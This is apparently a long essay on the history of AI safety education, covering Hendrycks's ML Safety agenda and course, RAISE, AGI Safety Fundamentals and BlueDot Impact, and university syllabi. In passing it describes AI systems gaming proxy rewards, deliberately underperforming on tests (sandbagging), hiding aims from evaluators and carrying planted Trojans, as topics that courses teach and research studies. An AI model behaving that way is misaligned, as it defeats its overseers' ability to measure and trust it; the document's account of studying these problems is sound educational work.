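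*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has 210 references, none of which is a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The forum ideas it includes had already been written up as preprints. For inner alignment, for example, it cites *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It has no heading for agent foundations. It starts with adversarial examples and changes in the data, which Krakovna had left off her 2016 list.

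### Proxy gaming and its other names

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses the boat-racing program that went in circles for points as an example of proxy gaming. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras and kill them.

Forum readers knew this problem as reward hacking, specification gaming or an instance of Goodhart's law, and classed it as a failure of outer alignment. These names were also used outside the forums. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes a paper on "specification-gaming" by Ryan Carey, who altered a few standard test environments, including a pinball game, so that the reward the program received differed from the true one. A program that used quantilization, which means choosing at random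 among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best, avoided gaming the reward. It also got more of the true reward than an ordinary program or one that imitated demonstrations.

Hendrycks and colleagues added a link to adversarial examples, a problem that many academics already studied. Suppose that one neural network has learned to score behaviour, and that engineers train a second network to maximise that score as its reward. The first network will overrate some behaviour by mistake, and training will push the second network towards those mistakes. Research on adversarial examples involves a similar search, usually by an attacker looking for a small change δ to an input, such as an image, that makes a classifier fail, with the size of the change limited by ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Researchers who know how to make a classifier hard to fool may therefore know something about making a reward hard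 to game.

The comparison is imperfect because the size limit keeps the altered image close to the original, while a network optimising for a high score has no such limit. A defence that works only for tiny changes might therefore do little against proxy gaming. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage researchers to study attacks that people can see or that the defender has not anticipated. They also say that researchers "may wish to avoid focusing too heavily" on any one simplification, which suggests that much of the work in this large research area may address the wrong version of the problem.

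Proxy gaming is a recurring topic in the newsletter. The first issue defines it as more capable models exploiting faults in a proxy and doing worse at the true objective. Issue 8 applies the term to a study of language models trained to score well on a model of human judgement. The researchers found that the problem also arises without further training, when a system writes several answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, and they worked out how the effect changes with scale. The later course covers proxy gaming under monitoring, as something to detect, and again near the end, as a possible route to existential catastrophe.

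### A course that a university could teach

Hendrycks spent eight months on the course before its release in 2022. In the Center for AI Safety's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, its organisers called AGI Safety Fundamentals the best resource for a conceptual overview but saw three gaps. No course introduced empirical safety research based on machine learning, and none had the lectures, readings and assignments of a normal university course. "Perhaps most importantly", they wrote, most existing material assumed readers with "higher-than-average openness to AI x-risk" (existential risk). They thought people trying to recruit machine-learning researchers should not assume this openness.

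The course has seven parts: a review of deep learning, hazard analysis, one part on each of the four headings, and existential risk. Students answer questions and write programs. They implement methods for adversarial robustness, detect anomalies, look for "Trojans" (hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model and can trigger), and use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics.

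The course's hazard analysis draws more on aviation and industry than on computer science. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, a participant's notes, lists several models of how accidents happen, including the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers of protection together stop most hazards. According to the notes, this and similar models assume a simple chain of causes, which complex systems do not follow, so the course also teaches a framework that treats safety as a property of the whole system. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the same participant, an engineer in the oil and gas industry with no work experience in machine learning, describes this way of thinking as especially valuable.

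The organisers left out research areas that had no empirical machine-learning component at the time. This rule delayed teaching on dangers that people had only argued about, including some that forum readers consider central. The lecture on reducing AI systems' tendency to seek power was not ready in 2022 because so little empirical work existed. A lecture covering mesa-optimisation, the forum's term for a trained system that pursues goals of its own, was also still to come.

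The course covers existential risk last, although the first lecture mentions existential hazards. The organisers say that a topics course normally ends with the broader importance of its material. By then students have spent weeks on technical problems that make sense without the argument about existential risk. The final assignment encourages them to evaluate the arguments for themselves. The Center for AI Safety later ran the course online over eight weeks for people with a background in deep learning, as its *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program* announced.

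### Does the framing bring researchers in?

Hendrycks explained his strategy in the Alignment Newsletter, to the readers who least needed persuading. The issue *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* includes *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* among its highlights, with a summary and an opinion by Hendrycks. Since he was writing about his own work, the opinion is better read as a case for the agenda than as an assessment of it.

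In that issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that he wanted over a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. He argued that safe systems need many small improvements, which "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers" could not produce. He thought that research exclusively about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most tasks) would never attract enough people in time, and that researchers who would not deal with existing risks would be even harder to interest in unprecedented ones. So he would try to win them over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments. He told the alignment community to stop sneering at people who work on problems such as adversarial attacks, and to welcome capable researchers who do not post on forums.

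He also said openly that he and his co-authors had avoided "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and had either hinted at existential risk or called it "permanent catastrophe".

But a researcher who already studies adversarial examples could read the agenda, learn that this counts as safety research, and carry on as before. The Vision Transformer paper in the first newsletter issue looks like work a computer-vision group would have done anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that adversarial robustness is less neglected than other safety problems. If enough people relabelled their work, safety research could grow to a third of machine learning without much more work on the dangers that worried Hendrycks.

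He answered with a list connecting each problem in the agenda to existential risk. Adversarial robustness is meant to prevent proxy gaming, and for proxy gaming itself he wrote only "Obvious." Anomaly detection could reveal engineered microbes, malicious users or deceptive AI systems, and honest models would help avoid treacherous turns.

Some of these connections are much closer than others. The one for adversarial robustness is specific, and another group supports it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit FAR.AI, argues that all current machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack and that this is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. The connection for better institutional decisions is looser, since it depends on leaders using forecasting tools well in a crisis. The full list appeared in a newsletter for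 alignment researchers, while the academics whose work it was meant to redirect received a version that hinted at the connections.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people who enter the field through a familiar problem later work on the part of it that matters for severe risks. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept that most will start with familiar problems. They suggest that popular problems that are ready to work on may suit newcomers better than neglected ones for which nobody has the right concepts yet. This is sensible advice for beginners, but it doesn't show that they later turn to the work that matters for severe risks.

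A record of who changed topics after reading the agenda would be good evidence. The first trial of the course provides much weaker evidence, because it was a summer programme that paid students a stipend, and nearly all the graduates had said they were interested in ML safety. Even so, *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that the programme made some students less interested in doing safety research. The organisers did not think this was necessarily bad, since many students had joined to find out whether the work suited them. Vael Gates and Collin Burns came closer to the intended audience when they asked machine-learning researchers to rate introductory readings.

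The implicit approach did not last long. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which the course uses for its final part, names x-risk in its title and describes speculative failure modes in an appendix. It also warns that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire, and recommends improving the balance between safety and capabilities. The course has a lecture on the same point. By this standard, a method that mainly makes systems more capable is a poor contribution to safety, even if it is relabelled as safety research. An academic who had seen only the 2021 agenda would not have known how much its lead author cared about this distinction.

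### The newsletters in 2026

Hendrycks called the ML Safety Newsletter monthly in its first issue, but that word was gone from the newsletter's description by the second. In June 2026, Reletter's directory page for the newsletter listed 18 issues, the last about four months old, and gave the frequency as "Infrequently". The page omitted issue 19, which was on the LessWrong page of Alice Blair, the newsletter's current writer, by about mid-March 2026. The newsletter has therefore had 19 issues in about four and a half years, or roughly one every three months.

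The Center writes far more often for people outside research. In the spring of 2023 it launched the AI Safety Newsletter for them, to cover developments beyond technical papers. It comes out about every two weeks with the promise "No technical background required", and it reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026. Its subjects that autumn included the dialogue on AI between the United States and China and an accord between the White House and six AI companies. The Center refers its subscribers to the older ML Safety Newsletter for "highly technical safety news".

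Issue 18 of the ML Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety as *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, has a layout that would have helped in 2021. Entries open with a one-sentence summary, and a passage headed "Why This Matters" explains to machine-learning researchers how a result relates to safety. For a method of extracting hidden knowledge from language models, the passage suggests that auditors could use it to find goals a model had developed in training. It also cautions that the researchers had tested the method only on fairly small models, with harmful behaviour they had deliberately trained in.

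## Building a course from existing readings: AGI Safety Fundamentals

Richard Ngo built the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) mostly out of forum posts, papers, book chapters and company blog posts that other people had published. He wrote little for it himself, whereas Hendrycks's course had its own lectures and assignments. An earlier group had tried to write an online course on the same subject from scratch and gave up after about two years.

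### RAISE and the cost of writing lessons

That earlier project, RAISE, began at a brainstorming session of a Dutch LessWrong group, whose members felt that academia was not fit to give AI safety the attention it deserved. Nine months later they had finished one pilot lesson, as they reported in *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity*. They planned an online course, with diplomas, for people who wanted to do safety research but could not find a good education in it.

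*RAISE post-mortem*, written by the founder, reports that more than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most did not show up consistently, so RAISE began to pay writers. Its income supported about one full-time worker on a low wage and never covered more than the next two months. The founder spent nearly all the available time on overhead and could review little of what the others wrote. Work sped up when the team moved to the EA Hotel, a residence for people with effective altruism projects, and grew to about four full-time workers. Then a major safety organisation ended its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down a grant application. The funders said they agreed with the aim but did not think the course was coming together.

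RAISE stopped in June 2019. Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, gave another reason for the closure: RAISE had attempted a study and found no significant improvement. The post-mortem does not mention a study, though both accounts could be true.

In a note added to the post-mortem in November 2021, the founder compared RAISE with AGISF, which by then looked likely to succeed. The founder played down money, seniority and time as explanations for the difference. The people in Cambridge were "simply using existing materials instead of creating their own", which made a course far easier to produce and let them concentrate on delivering it. The founder was "honestly perplexed" that nobody around RAISE had thought of this.

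When the founder posted the same note under Ngo's announcement of the next AGISF round, Ngo replied that he was confused about it too, since the two of them had talked about RAISE at the time. His immediate reasons for reusing texts were that he had copied the format of other courses that effective altruism groups ran at universities, and that he had no time to write much himself. He thought the more important difference was that he had started with a specific group of people who had a problem, and made the simplest thing that would solve it. He had asked himself what would have helped him most when he was new. In 2019 he was perhaps still too busy working out AI safety for himself to think about explaining it to others.

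Reuse explains why AGISF was quick to produce, but I doubt that it is the whole difference.

RAISE had fewer good texts to reuse. Three of the four core readings in week 2 of the late-2021 curriculum date from 2019 or later. Choosing texts also takes knowledge of the field, and the RAISE founder admitted to having little technical understanding of it, whereas Ngo had been a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. A commenter named Habryka told Leong that the people at RAISE seemed to have neither alignment research experience nor the technical background they were trying to teach, and thought this had led them to teach obvious things instead of useful ones. A team with that weakness could have picked poor readings as easily as it wrote poor lessons, though it would have lost less time.

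### From a reading group to a course

AGISF began as an attempt to fix a struggling reading group in Cambridge, England. Members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers lacked context and did not come back, and experienced members kept having to explain the same concepts. In November 2020 Ngo discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan of the local effective altruism group and offered to put together a curriculum.

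The first round ran from January to March 2021 and was partly meant to train future discussion leaders. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups took the course in two groups of five, one led by Ngo and the other by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Ngo then revised the readings substantially. Erwan expected about 50 applications for the summer round and got about 260.

Some people already in the field thought the course unnecessary because they had worked through the sources on their own and suspected that any serious newcomer could do the same. One of the organisers later conceded that people willing to do this were plausibly the ones who would make good researchers, but even they would lose a lot of time and might miss the most important pieces while searching forums. Other critics feared that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it. The organisers pointed out that most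 applicants wanted to work on safety, and that any extra attention the course drew to AGI hardly mattered after ChatGPT, though they admitted that this did not satisfy everyone.

### The format in late 2021

By late 2021 the course had eight weeks of readings, numbered 0 to 7, followed by several weeks for a final project of each participant's choice. Week 0 was an optional introduction to machine learning, with a lecture and group exercises. In each of the other weeks, participants read for up to about two hours, then met for 90 minutes, usually online, in groups of four to six with a facilitator. Roughly the first half of the readings covered the arguments for worrying about AGI. The second half covered proposed technical solutions and ended with a week on governance.

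Ngo wrote that the latest round, in summer 2021, had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. In a fuller account, the organisers reported 168 accepted participants and 28 facilitators. About 120 of the participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

The organisers grouped participants with similar backgrounds. They ranked everyone by estimated knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career level, then divided the ranking into sets of 15. Each set got three facilitators of a similar level, and a scheduling program looked for three weekly times that would split the set into groups of five. Scheduling was less smooth in practice because the polling tool offered people in India only one hour of the day instead of 24. But grouping people by background dealt with the reading group's original problem, which was that beginners and experts met together.

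The 15 facilitators who answered a survey had read, on average, 68 per cent of the core readings before the course, so they were learning too. Organisers expected a shortage of facilitators with relevant expertise and offered to pay them $1,000 each in the following round.

### How Ngo made the texts teachable

Few of the authors had written for beginners, and only Ngo wrote a piece specifically for this course, which was a short introduction to machine learning.

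Ngo introduced each week's readings with a short summary of the key ideas, naming the texts and the point he wanted participants to take from each. In week 3, for example, he explained that the first scenario in Paul Christiano's piece on how AI might cause a catastrophe concerns outer misalignment and the second concerns inner misalignment.

Ngo also shortened the readings. Participants read six pages of a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on why progress in AI might suddenly speed up, and watched the first 36 and a half minutes of a lecture on reinforcement learning. They read a paper on summarising books only as far as the end of one subsection of its findings. For several machine-learning papers, Ngo assigned the accompanying blog post instead. One of these papers was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Krakovna had listed for technical readers. Its blog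 post took 15 minutes to read. Ngo therefore made academic literature easier for forum readers, as well as forum writing easier for academic readers, but he left out most of the experimental detail.

Every core reading had an estimated time, from 10 minutes to an hour. The estimates let people with jobs plan their week and made Ngo choose between readings, since a long text left less time for others. Participants in the summer round spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, including the meeting.

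Ngo offered substitutes, among the further readings, for texts that people already knew. The curriculum did not aim to teach programming or practical machine learning.

Each week also had discussion prompts and two exercises, and participants were supposed to do one of the exercises. These were mostly longer questions to think about, and they were the least popular part of the summer round, with an average rating of 5.7 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the readings, 7.8 for the discussions and 8.4 for the facilitators. Many participants skipped the exercises because nobody asked about them in the meeting, but they did the readings partly because they would have to discuss them. Many named this accountability as a main benefit. Only 83 of the 168 participants filled in the survey, and they were probably the more committed ones.

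### Week 2, reading by reading

Week 2 covers how an AGI might come to have goals that conflict with ours. Ngo's introduction combines four core readings of very different kinds into a single argument.

The argument starts with outer alignment, the problem of writing a reward that captures what people want. The reading is *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (2020), a 15-minute DeepMind blog post by Krakovna and colleagues. It collects cases of misbehaviour on toy problems, similar to the boat that circled for points.

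Ngo next assigns the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimisation* (2019), a forum sequence by Hubinger and colleagues, as a 30-minute reading. It argues that even the "right" reward might produce a system with undesirable goals, which is the problem of inner alignment. Without this reading, someone might conclude from the preceding material that a better reward would solve everything.

It is still not obvious that a trained system would pursue goals in a way that should worry anyone. For this step, participants spend 25 minutes reading two sections of *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He explains what worrying goal-directedness would consist of and why people are likely to build systems that have it.

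The last reading is a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which takes 45 minutes. Bostrom argues, as Omohundro had before him, that almost any goal would lead an AGI to seek survival and resources, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. If he is right, a system with the wrong goals is dangerous even when those goals sound harmless. The four readings take 115 minutes in total.

Carlsmith's report was a late addition. A participant from an earlier round had noticed that a text on whether people would build goal-directed systems was now optional, and that all the required readings assumed they would. This participant had once believed that any superintelligence must pursue a goal, and had learned otherwise only from Ngo's own writing. Ngo agreed that the question was important but said he had not found a text on it that fully satisfied him, then thought of Carlsmith's report and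 swapped it in. The report is last in the list of readings, but the introduction discusses it before Bostrom because the argument needs it there. Gaps like this are easy to fix in a course made of existing texts, as long as someone has written a suitable one.

Some steps have stronger support than others. Krakovna and colleagues describe things that trained systems had done, while the other three readings mostly argue about systems that did not yet exist. The introduction also distinguishes between outer and inner alignment without mentioning an objection that Shah had passed on to newsletter readers earlier in 2021, that nobody had said how good a "good" reward must be. Participants in the summer round, who used the previous version of the curriculum, often said afterwards that this distinction still confused them. A few found the readings very "philosophical" and wanted more about current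 machine learning.

### What BlueDot changed in 2024

The team behind AGISF founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 and ran the course under the new name from February 2023, still with Ngo's curriculum. According to a participant's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, the course spent two weeks on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too complex for people to judge directly, and offered a choice between governance and agent foundations in the final week. A later version dropped agent foundations.

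The next alignment round did not start until March 2024. Adam Jones reviewed it for BlueDot in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) and found that participants liked most of the readings. Core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 over 6,118 ratings. The least popular readings included an article about the chip maker Nvidia, which BlueDot removed, and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. BlueDot publicly asked for better introductions to that subject.

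Very low ratings came about equally from people who found a text too easy and people who found it too hard. Jones took this as a sign that the level was right and that BlueDot did not need to split the course by technical skill. An even split does not show that the level was right, because a course that suited neither group could also produce one. His better argument is that very low ratings were rare.

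Optional readings seldom had more than 20 readers each. Jones reasonably decided to focus on the core readings, but this means that moving a text to the optional list almost removes it from the course.

In one discussion activity, participants placed themselves for or against a series of statements, but they agreed with one another too much. Jones's remedy was to look for more controversial statements. He also found that groups got further when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked only what was wrong with it. Asking for improvements probably makes for a better meeting, although it partly assumes that the proposal is worth improving.

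Attendance fell most sharply when the projects began, from 74 per cent at the last session on the readings to 54 per cent at the next one. BlueDot had rearranged the groups at that point to put people with similar projects together. Participants and facilitators disliked this, and several said it had broken up groups whose members had got to know each other.

For the June round BlueDot Impact kept the groups together and made two changes to the readings:

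- **It removed week 0.** The introduction to machine learning had no discussion of its own and fell in the same week as an icebreaker meeting, and people confused the two. BlueDot moved the essential parts into week 1 and made some of the rest optional.
- **It added a session on robustness, unlearning and control.** Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Control had sat awkwardly in the governance week, and participants had asked for the other two topics. An extra session also brought the course up to eight, the usual number at BlueDot.

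Robustness, the first heading in Hendrycks's 2021 agenda, thus got a place in the course three years later.

### Results of the June round

| Round | Attended last session on the readings | Submitted a project | Submitted a project that BlueDot rated high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | not reported |
| March 2024 | 74% (later given as 71%) | 36% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

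Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, suggested that attendance had fallen slightly because the new session made the course a week longer. The rise in projects is larger and more encouraging, but BlueDot did not know which of its changes had helped. It had kept groups together and introduced templates for proposals and write-ups, weekly goals, and examples of earlier work. The quality ratings are harder to compare because BlueDot recruited outside judges for the first time in June.

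The second session, "What is AI alignment?", covered much the same subject as week 2 in 2021 and was the weakest. It was the only session whose resources had an average rating of 4 or less out of 5, and BlueDot Impact admitted that its learning objectives were unclear. Some facilitators said the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. BlueDot agreed, blamed the second session in particular, and reported that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of such risks. One facilitator objected that the techniques in the course did not help people see how to address the fundamental problems of alignment.

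Enough texts seem to have been available. A later version of the session, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, still includes Bostrom on instrumental convergence, along with newer pieces on inner misalignment and on systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. The difficulty may have been connecting them, which Ngo's introduction did in three paragraphs.

The mechanistic interpretability session had the highest ratings but also drew the most complaints, because several participants found the texts very hard. Some suggested spreading them over two weeks. BlueDot had also underestimated how long technical texts took to read, as a few people had complained in March. BlueDot was already considering dropping control, one round after adding it, because later sessions did not build on it and good readings were scarce.

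By this time BlueDot was writing much more of its own material. In March it had written an introduction to supervising complex tasks because it could find no good alternative, and participants particularly appreciated it. RAISE had also written its own lessons, but before it had a course to test them in, whereas BlueDot had several rounds of participants who could show it where the existing texts fell short.

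### The course in 2026

BlueDot Impact replaced the alignment course in 2025 with a new one called Technical AI Safety. A short version of the old course, the *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, had its final round in February of that year. BlueDot also merged the AI Safety Fundamentals website into its own, because many students took courses in both AI safety and biosecurity and a single site was easier to maintain. The old name is still used elsewhere, for instance in the spring 2026 curriculum of a student group at MIT.

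According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the new course is free and takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour online discussion with a facilitator. The groups are larger and the meetings longer than in 2021. BlueDot wants researchers, engineers and people early in their careers, and expects them to know roughly how companies train language models.

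The subject matter has moved closer to the work of AI companies and the organisations that test their models. A participant's outline of the 2025 course, also called *Technical AI Safety*, mentions Anthropic's research on poisoned training data, the evaluator METR's approach to testing, and work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on detecting models that hide their aims. The course still assigns small portions. One part of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, on training safer models, allots 25 minutes to three resources, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

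BlueDot now spreads what AGISF taught in one course over several. The correspondence is approximate:

| Part of AGISF in late 2021 | Nearest BlueDot course in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0: machine learning | AI Foundations, for self-study | 2 hours |
| Weeks 1–3: the arguments about AGI | AGI Strategy | 25 hours |
| Weeks 4–6: technical proposals | Technical AI Safety | 30 hours |
| Week 7: governance | Frontier AI Governance | 25 hours |
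| Final project | Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 hours |

All five courses together would take 112 hours. Most people will presumably take one or two, and the arguments about AGI are the most important material they could miss. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy before the technical course but does not require it. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* says the technical course begins with a brief account of the problem, and a machine-learning researcher with little time could skip AGI Strategy and get only that account.

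Any problems with the new course are harder to identify than those with the old one. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which covers its blog up to about early June, lists participants' projects, career stories and advice on choosing a course, but no retrospective like the two Jones wrote in 2024.

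## Bringing the readings into universities

BlueDot could assign whatever it liked, because nobody took its courses for a degree. At universities, alignment readings have appeared in student reading groups, courses for credit and textbooks. A student group needs no approval and can start with a borrowed curriculum. A lecturer who runs a course for credit has to set work that can be marked and be prepared to defend the readings to colleagues and students. With a textbook, nobody has to defend a reading list, but somebody has to rewrite years of posts and papers as continuous prose.

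### CHAI's rated bibliography

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university centre, made a reading list before any of these courses existed. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* to about December 2016, some four months after the centre opened. The bibliography has 14 categories, one of which, cybersecurity, has no entries. The first few categories cover background subjects such as probability, game theory and machine learning. Most of the others cover research problems, including corrigibility (designing systems that do not resist being changed or switched off), preference inference and transparency. Cognitive science and moral theory come last.

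CHAI gave entries a priority from 1, the highest, to 5. Readers could set a threshold for the whole page or for one category and hide everything below it, so someone with little time could view only the entries marked 1. Krakovna's list from the same year had no priority ratings or filter.

Within each category, CHAI listed published articles, unpublished articles and blog posts under separate headings. Academics could see which works had probably been through review, which they couldn't tell from the entries in Shah's newsletter. But CHAI used the same priority scale for all three kinds of work. Three of Paul Christiano's blog posts have a priority of 1, including *Approval-directed agents*, which proposes that an AI system should take whatever action a person would rate highest after thinking about it at length. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Stuart Russell, who headed CHAI, and three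 colleagues, has a lower priority of 2.

Christiano wrote about half of the blog posts, and only one entry is labeled LessWrong. CHAI was evidently willing to rank informal writing above papers, but it took most of it from researchers' own blogs rather than the forums.

An archived copy of the bibliography has no revision date and no entries newer than 2016, but people went on recommending it for years. Krakovna referred readers to it for the topics she had left out, and the Psychology of Technology Institute included it in *AI Ethics & Implications*, a reading list that also includes a survey from 2019. CHAI may have revised the live version later, since 80,000 Hours eventually described it as more up to date than Leike's syllabus.

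### Reading groups that students run

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs an introductory reading group called AI Safety Fundamentals. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes eight weeks of meetings in small sections with teaching assistants, and a self-paced introduction to machine learning. There is no work between meetings.

This makes the group easy to join, but it leaves much less time for reading than AGISF participants had. BAIST (2024), the equivalent group at Brown University, fits about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion into one weekly meeting. AGISF had produced a version for groups that wanted to read during meetings, and a Centre for Effective Altruism page directed organisers to it. Groups that do this need texts that people can finish during the session, which rules out most research papers and many forum posts unless someone shortens them.

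MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) gives outer and inner alignment a week each, then covers threat models, ways of controlling and supervising AI systems, interpretability, governance and careers. The summer curriculum is nearly the same as the spring one, but the organisers revised the week on interpretability and testing, dropping alignment auditing from the description and adding evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. They could make these changes within months because they didn't need a committee's approval.

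Nobody has to make such revisions, though. In autumn 2025, the Toronto student group TAISI offered a curriculum it called "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course, which BlueDot replaced that year.

Some groups are closer to a graduate seminar. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) sets out 15 weeks on interpretability alone, starting with four on its purpose.

### What a lecturer needs from a reading

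Roger Grosse taught AI alignment at the University of Toronto in early 2024. As far as he knew, this was the fifth time a major university had offered the subject as a regular course, and three of the other four were less than six months old. In *About This Course* he told students that many of the field's foundational ideas were "scattered across the Internet" in forms that are hard to absorb or evaluate.

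Grosse used papers in the style of a machine-learning conference where he could. There were plenty on robustness and mechanistic interpretability, so students presented and discussed them. He lectured on topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. Roughly the first half of the course covered idealised models of powerful AI, such as perfect planners, which is close to the agent foundations work that BlueDot had dropped from its course. Students could learn these ideas without reading a forum post, but they had to rely on Grosse's account of them. He also promised tips for interpreting the wider literature.

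Assessment gives lecturers another reason to prefer papers. In UMass' *CS 690S* (2026), written critiques of the readings count for a fifth of the grade. Students have to explain how each reading differs from earlier work, name a strength and a weakness, and suggest or cite a follow-up. They can start from the related-work section of a conference paper, but if a forum post mentions no earlier research, they would have to find it themselves.

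Stanford's CS 120 has weekly quizzes on the required readings and "builds mainly on technical AI research papers" (Stanford, 2025). According to the course page, the organisers chose readings from a broader range of scholars because white men in rich countries wrote much of the recent work on existential risk.

In Peter Henderson's course *COS 598A* at Princeton University (2025), students debated works in panels. One student presented the work, two defended it as if they were reviewers who wanted to accept it, and two criticised it. The rest of the class scored it before and after the debate, on a scale like the ones conference reviewers use. This format would suit a forum post, because if a panel chose one, the class would give it a rough version of the peer review it had never had.

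### Counting the readings at Princeton and Harvard

The Princeton course lists readings for every teaching week after the first. Boaz Barak's graduate course at Harvard, *CS 2881R* (2025), lists them for three weeks, which cover language-model training, recursive self-improvement, and scheming and deception.

In the table, a paper is any work available from a journal, a conference or a preprint server, regardless of who employs its authors. A forum post is a work whose main version is on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. A lab publication is a work that an AI company published only on its own site. "Other" includes personal blogs, legal documents and reports from research organisations. A work listed in two different weeks counts once.

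| | Princeton, spring 2025 | Harvard, autumn 2025 (three weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 108 (88%) | 22 (63%) |
| Forum posts | 4 (3%) | 0 |
| Lab publications | 7 (6%) | 1 (3%) |
| Other | 4 (3%) | 12 (34%) |
| Total | 123 | 35 |

This rule favours papers. For example, *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts as a paper at Princeton because it is also a preprint, although AGISF assigned it as a forum sequence. Counting it as forum writing would raise the forum's share at Princeton only to 4 per cent.

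The four forum posts on Princeton's syllabus are all in technical weeks. Shah's post, in the week on specifying rewards, argues that people who sort failures into "outer" and "inner" misalignment are often confused. The other three are in the week on mechanistic interpretability. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the non-profit Redwood Research, presents a method for testing an explanation of what a network is doing. *The Logit Lens*, by a pseudonymous author, shows what a language model would predict if it had to answer partway through its computation. *Fact Finding* investigates how models store facts.

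The Princeton course did not use forum posts to persuade students that AI is dangerous, and its introductory week had no readings. AGISF, however, had used forum writing in its opening weeks to build the case for concern. This may be because a lecturer can more easily defend including a post that describes a method, since students can run the method and see whether it works, which they can't do with an argument about future systems. Princeton students chose from suggested readings, so a post could be on the list all semester without anyone opening it.

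Harvard's readings include a lot of unreviewed writing, though none from the forums. Most of it is in the week on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that speed up the development of better AI systems. Eight of that week's 13 resources are not papers. The required ones include a recorded talk on how fast AI might take off and an essay on three types of intelligence explosion. Few papers exist on the subject, and Barak seems to have used work from research organisations and individual bloggers instead.

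He made the general case for the course in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which the course page tells students to read. The post has a section called "Why AI Safety?" and ends with a homework assignment for people who want a seat. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* explains that the assignment was to recreate a paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally. The lecturers chose among applicants by their score, interest and background.

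Forum readers could suggest readings for the list in the comments on *Call for suggestions*. One commenter's suggestions included the scenario *AI 2027*, recent project ideas from Redwood Research, and a study of how long a task AI systems can complete. None of the commenter's suggestions appears in the resources for the week on self-improvement, though several would have fit there.

Writing also went from the course to the forum. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students in the Harvard course, which was built largely from papers, posted notes on its first week to LessWrong. The notes covered the required reading, Barak's lecture and a student experiment.

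Students gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5 in the university's evaluation, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). Of the 65 people enrolled, 44 responded. They had all worked to get in, so the rating is weak evidence of how a less motivated class would respond to the same material.

Universities have adopted the forums' vocabulary more than their posts. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day module, covers outer and inner alignment on its first morning, followed by deceptive alignment and "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. That afternoon, students study specification gaming in small simulated worlds. To pass, they write 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail. David Krueger, who in 2023 urged forum authors to write for academic venues, was a guest tutor.

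### Two textbooks

The Turing Seminar, a French course that became a textbook, was adapted from AGISF. *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, from an organisation that teaches AI safety at French universities, describes the seminar as an accredited course with talks, workshops and exercises. It ran at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's most selective institutions. A version for master's students at Ulm had ten two-hour sessions.

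The teachers then decided that the readings were a problem. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, they complained that AI safety courses relied on "a patchwork of many external links to blog posts and research papers". The texts differed so much in style and technical depth that students struggled to learn from them in sequence. Unlike RAISE, the French group had already taught a course and knew which explanations it needed.

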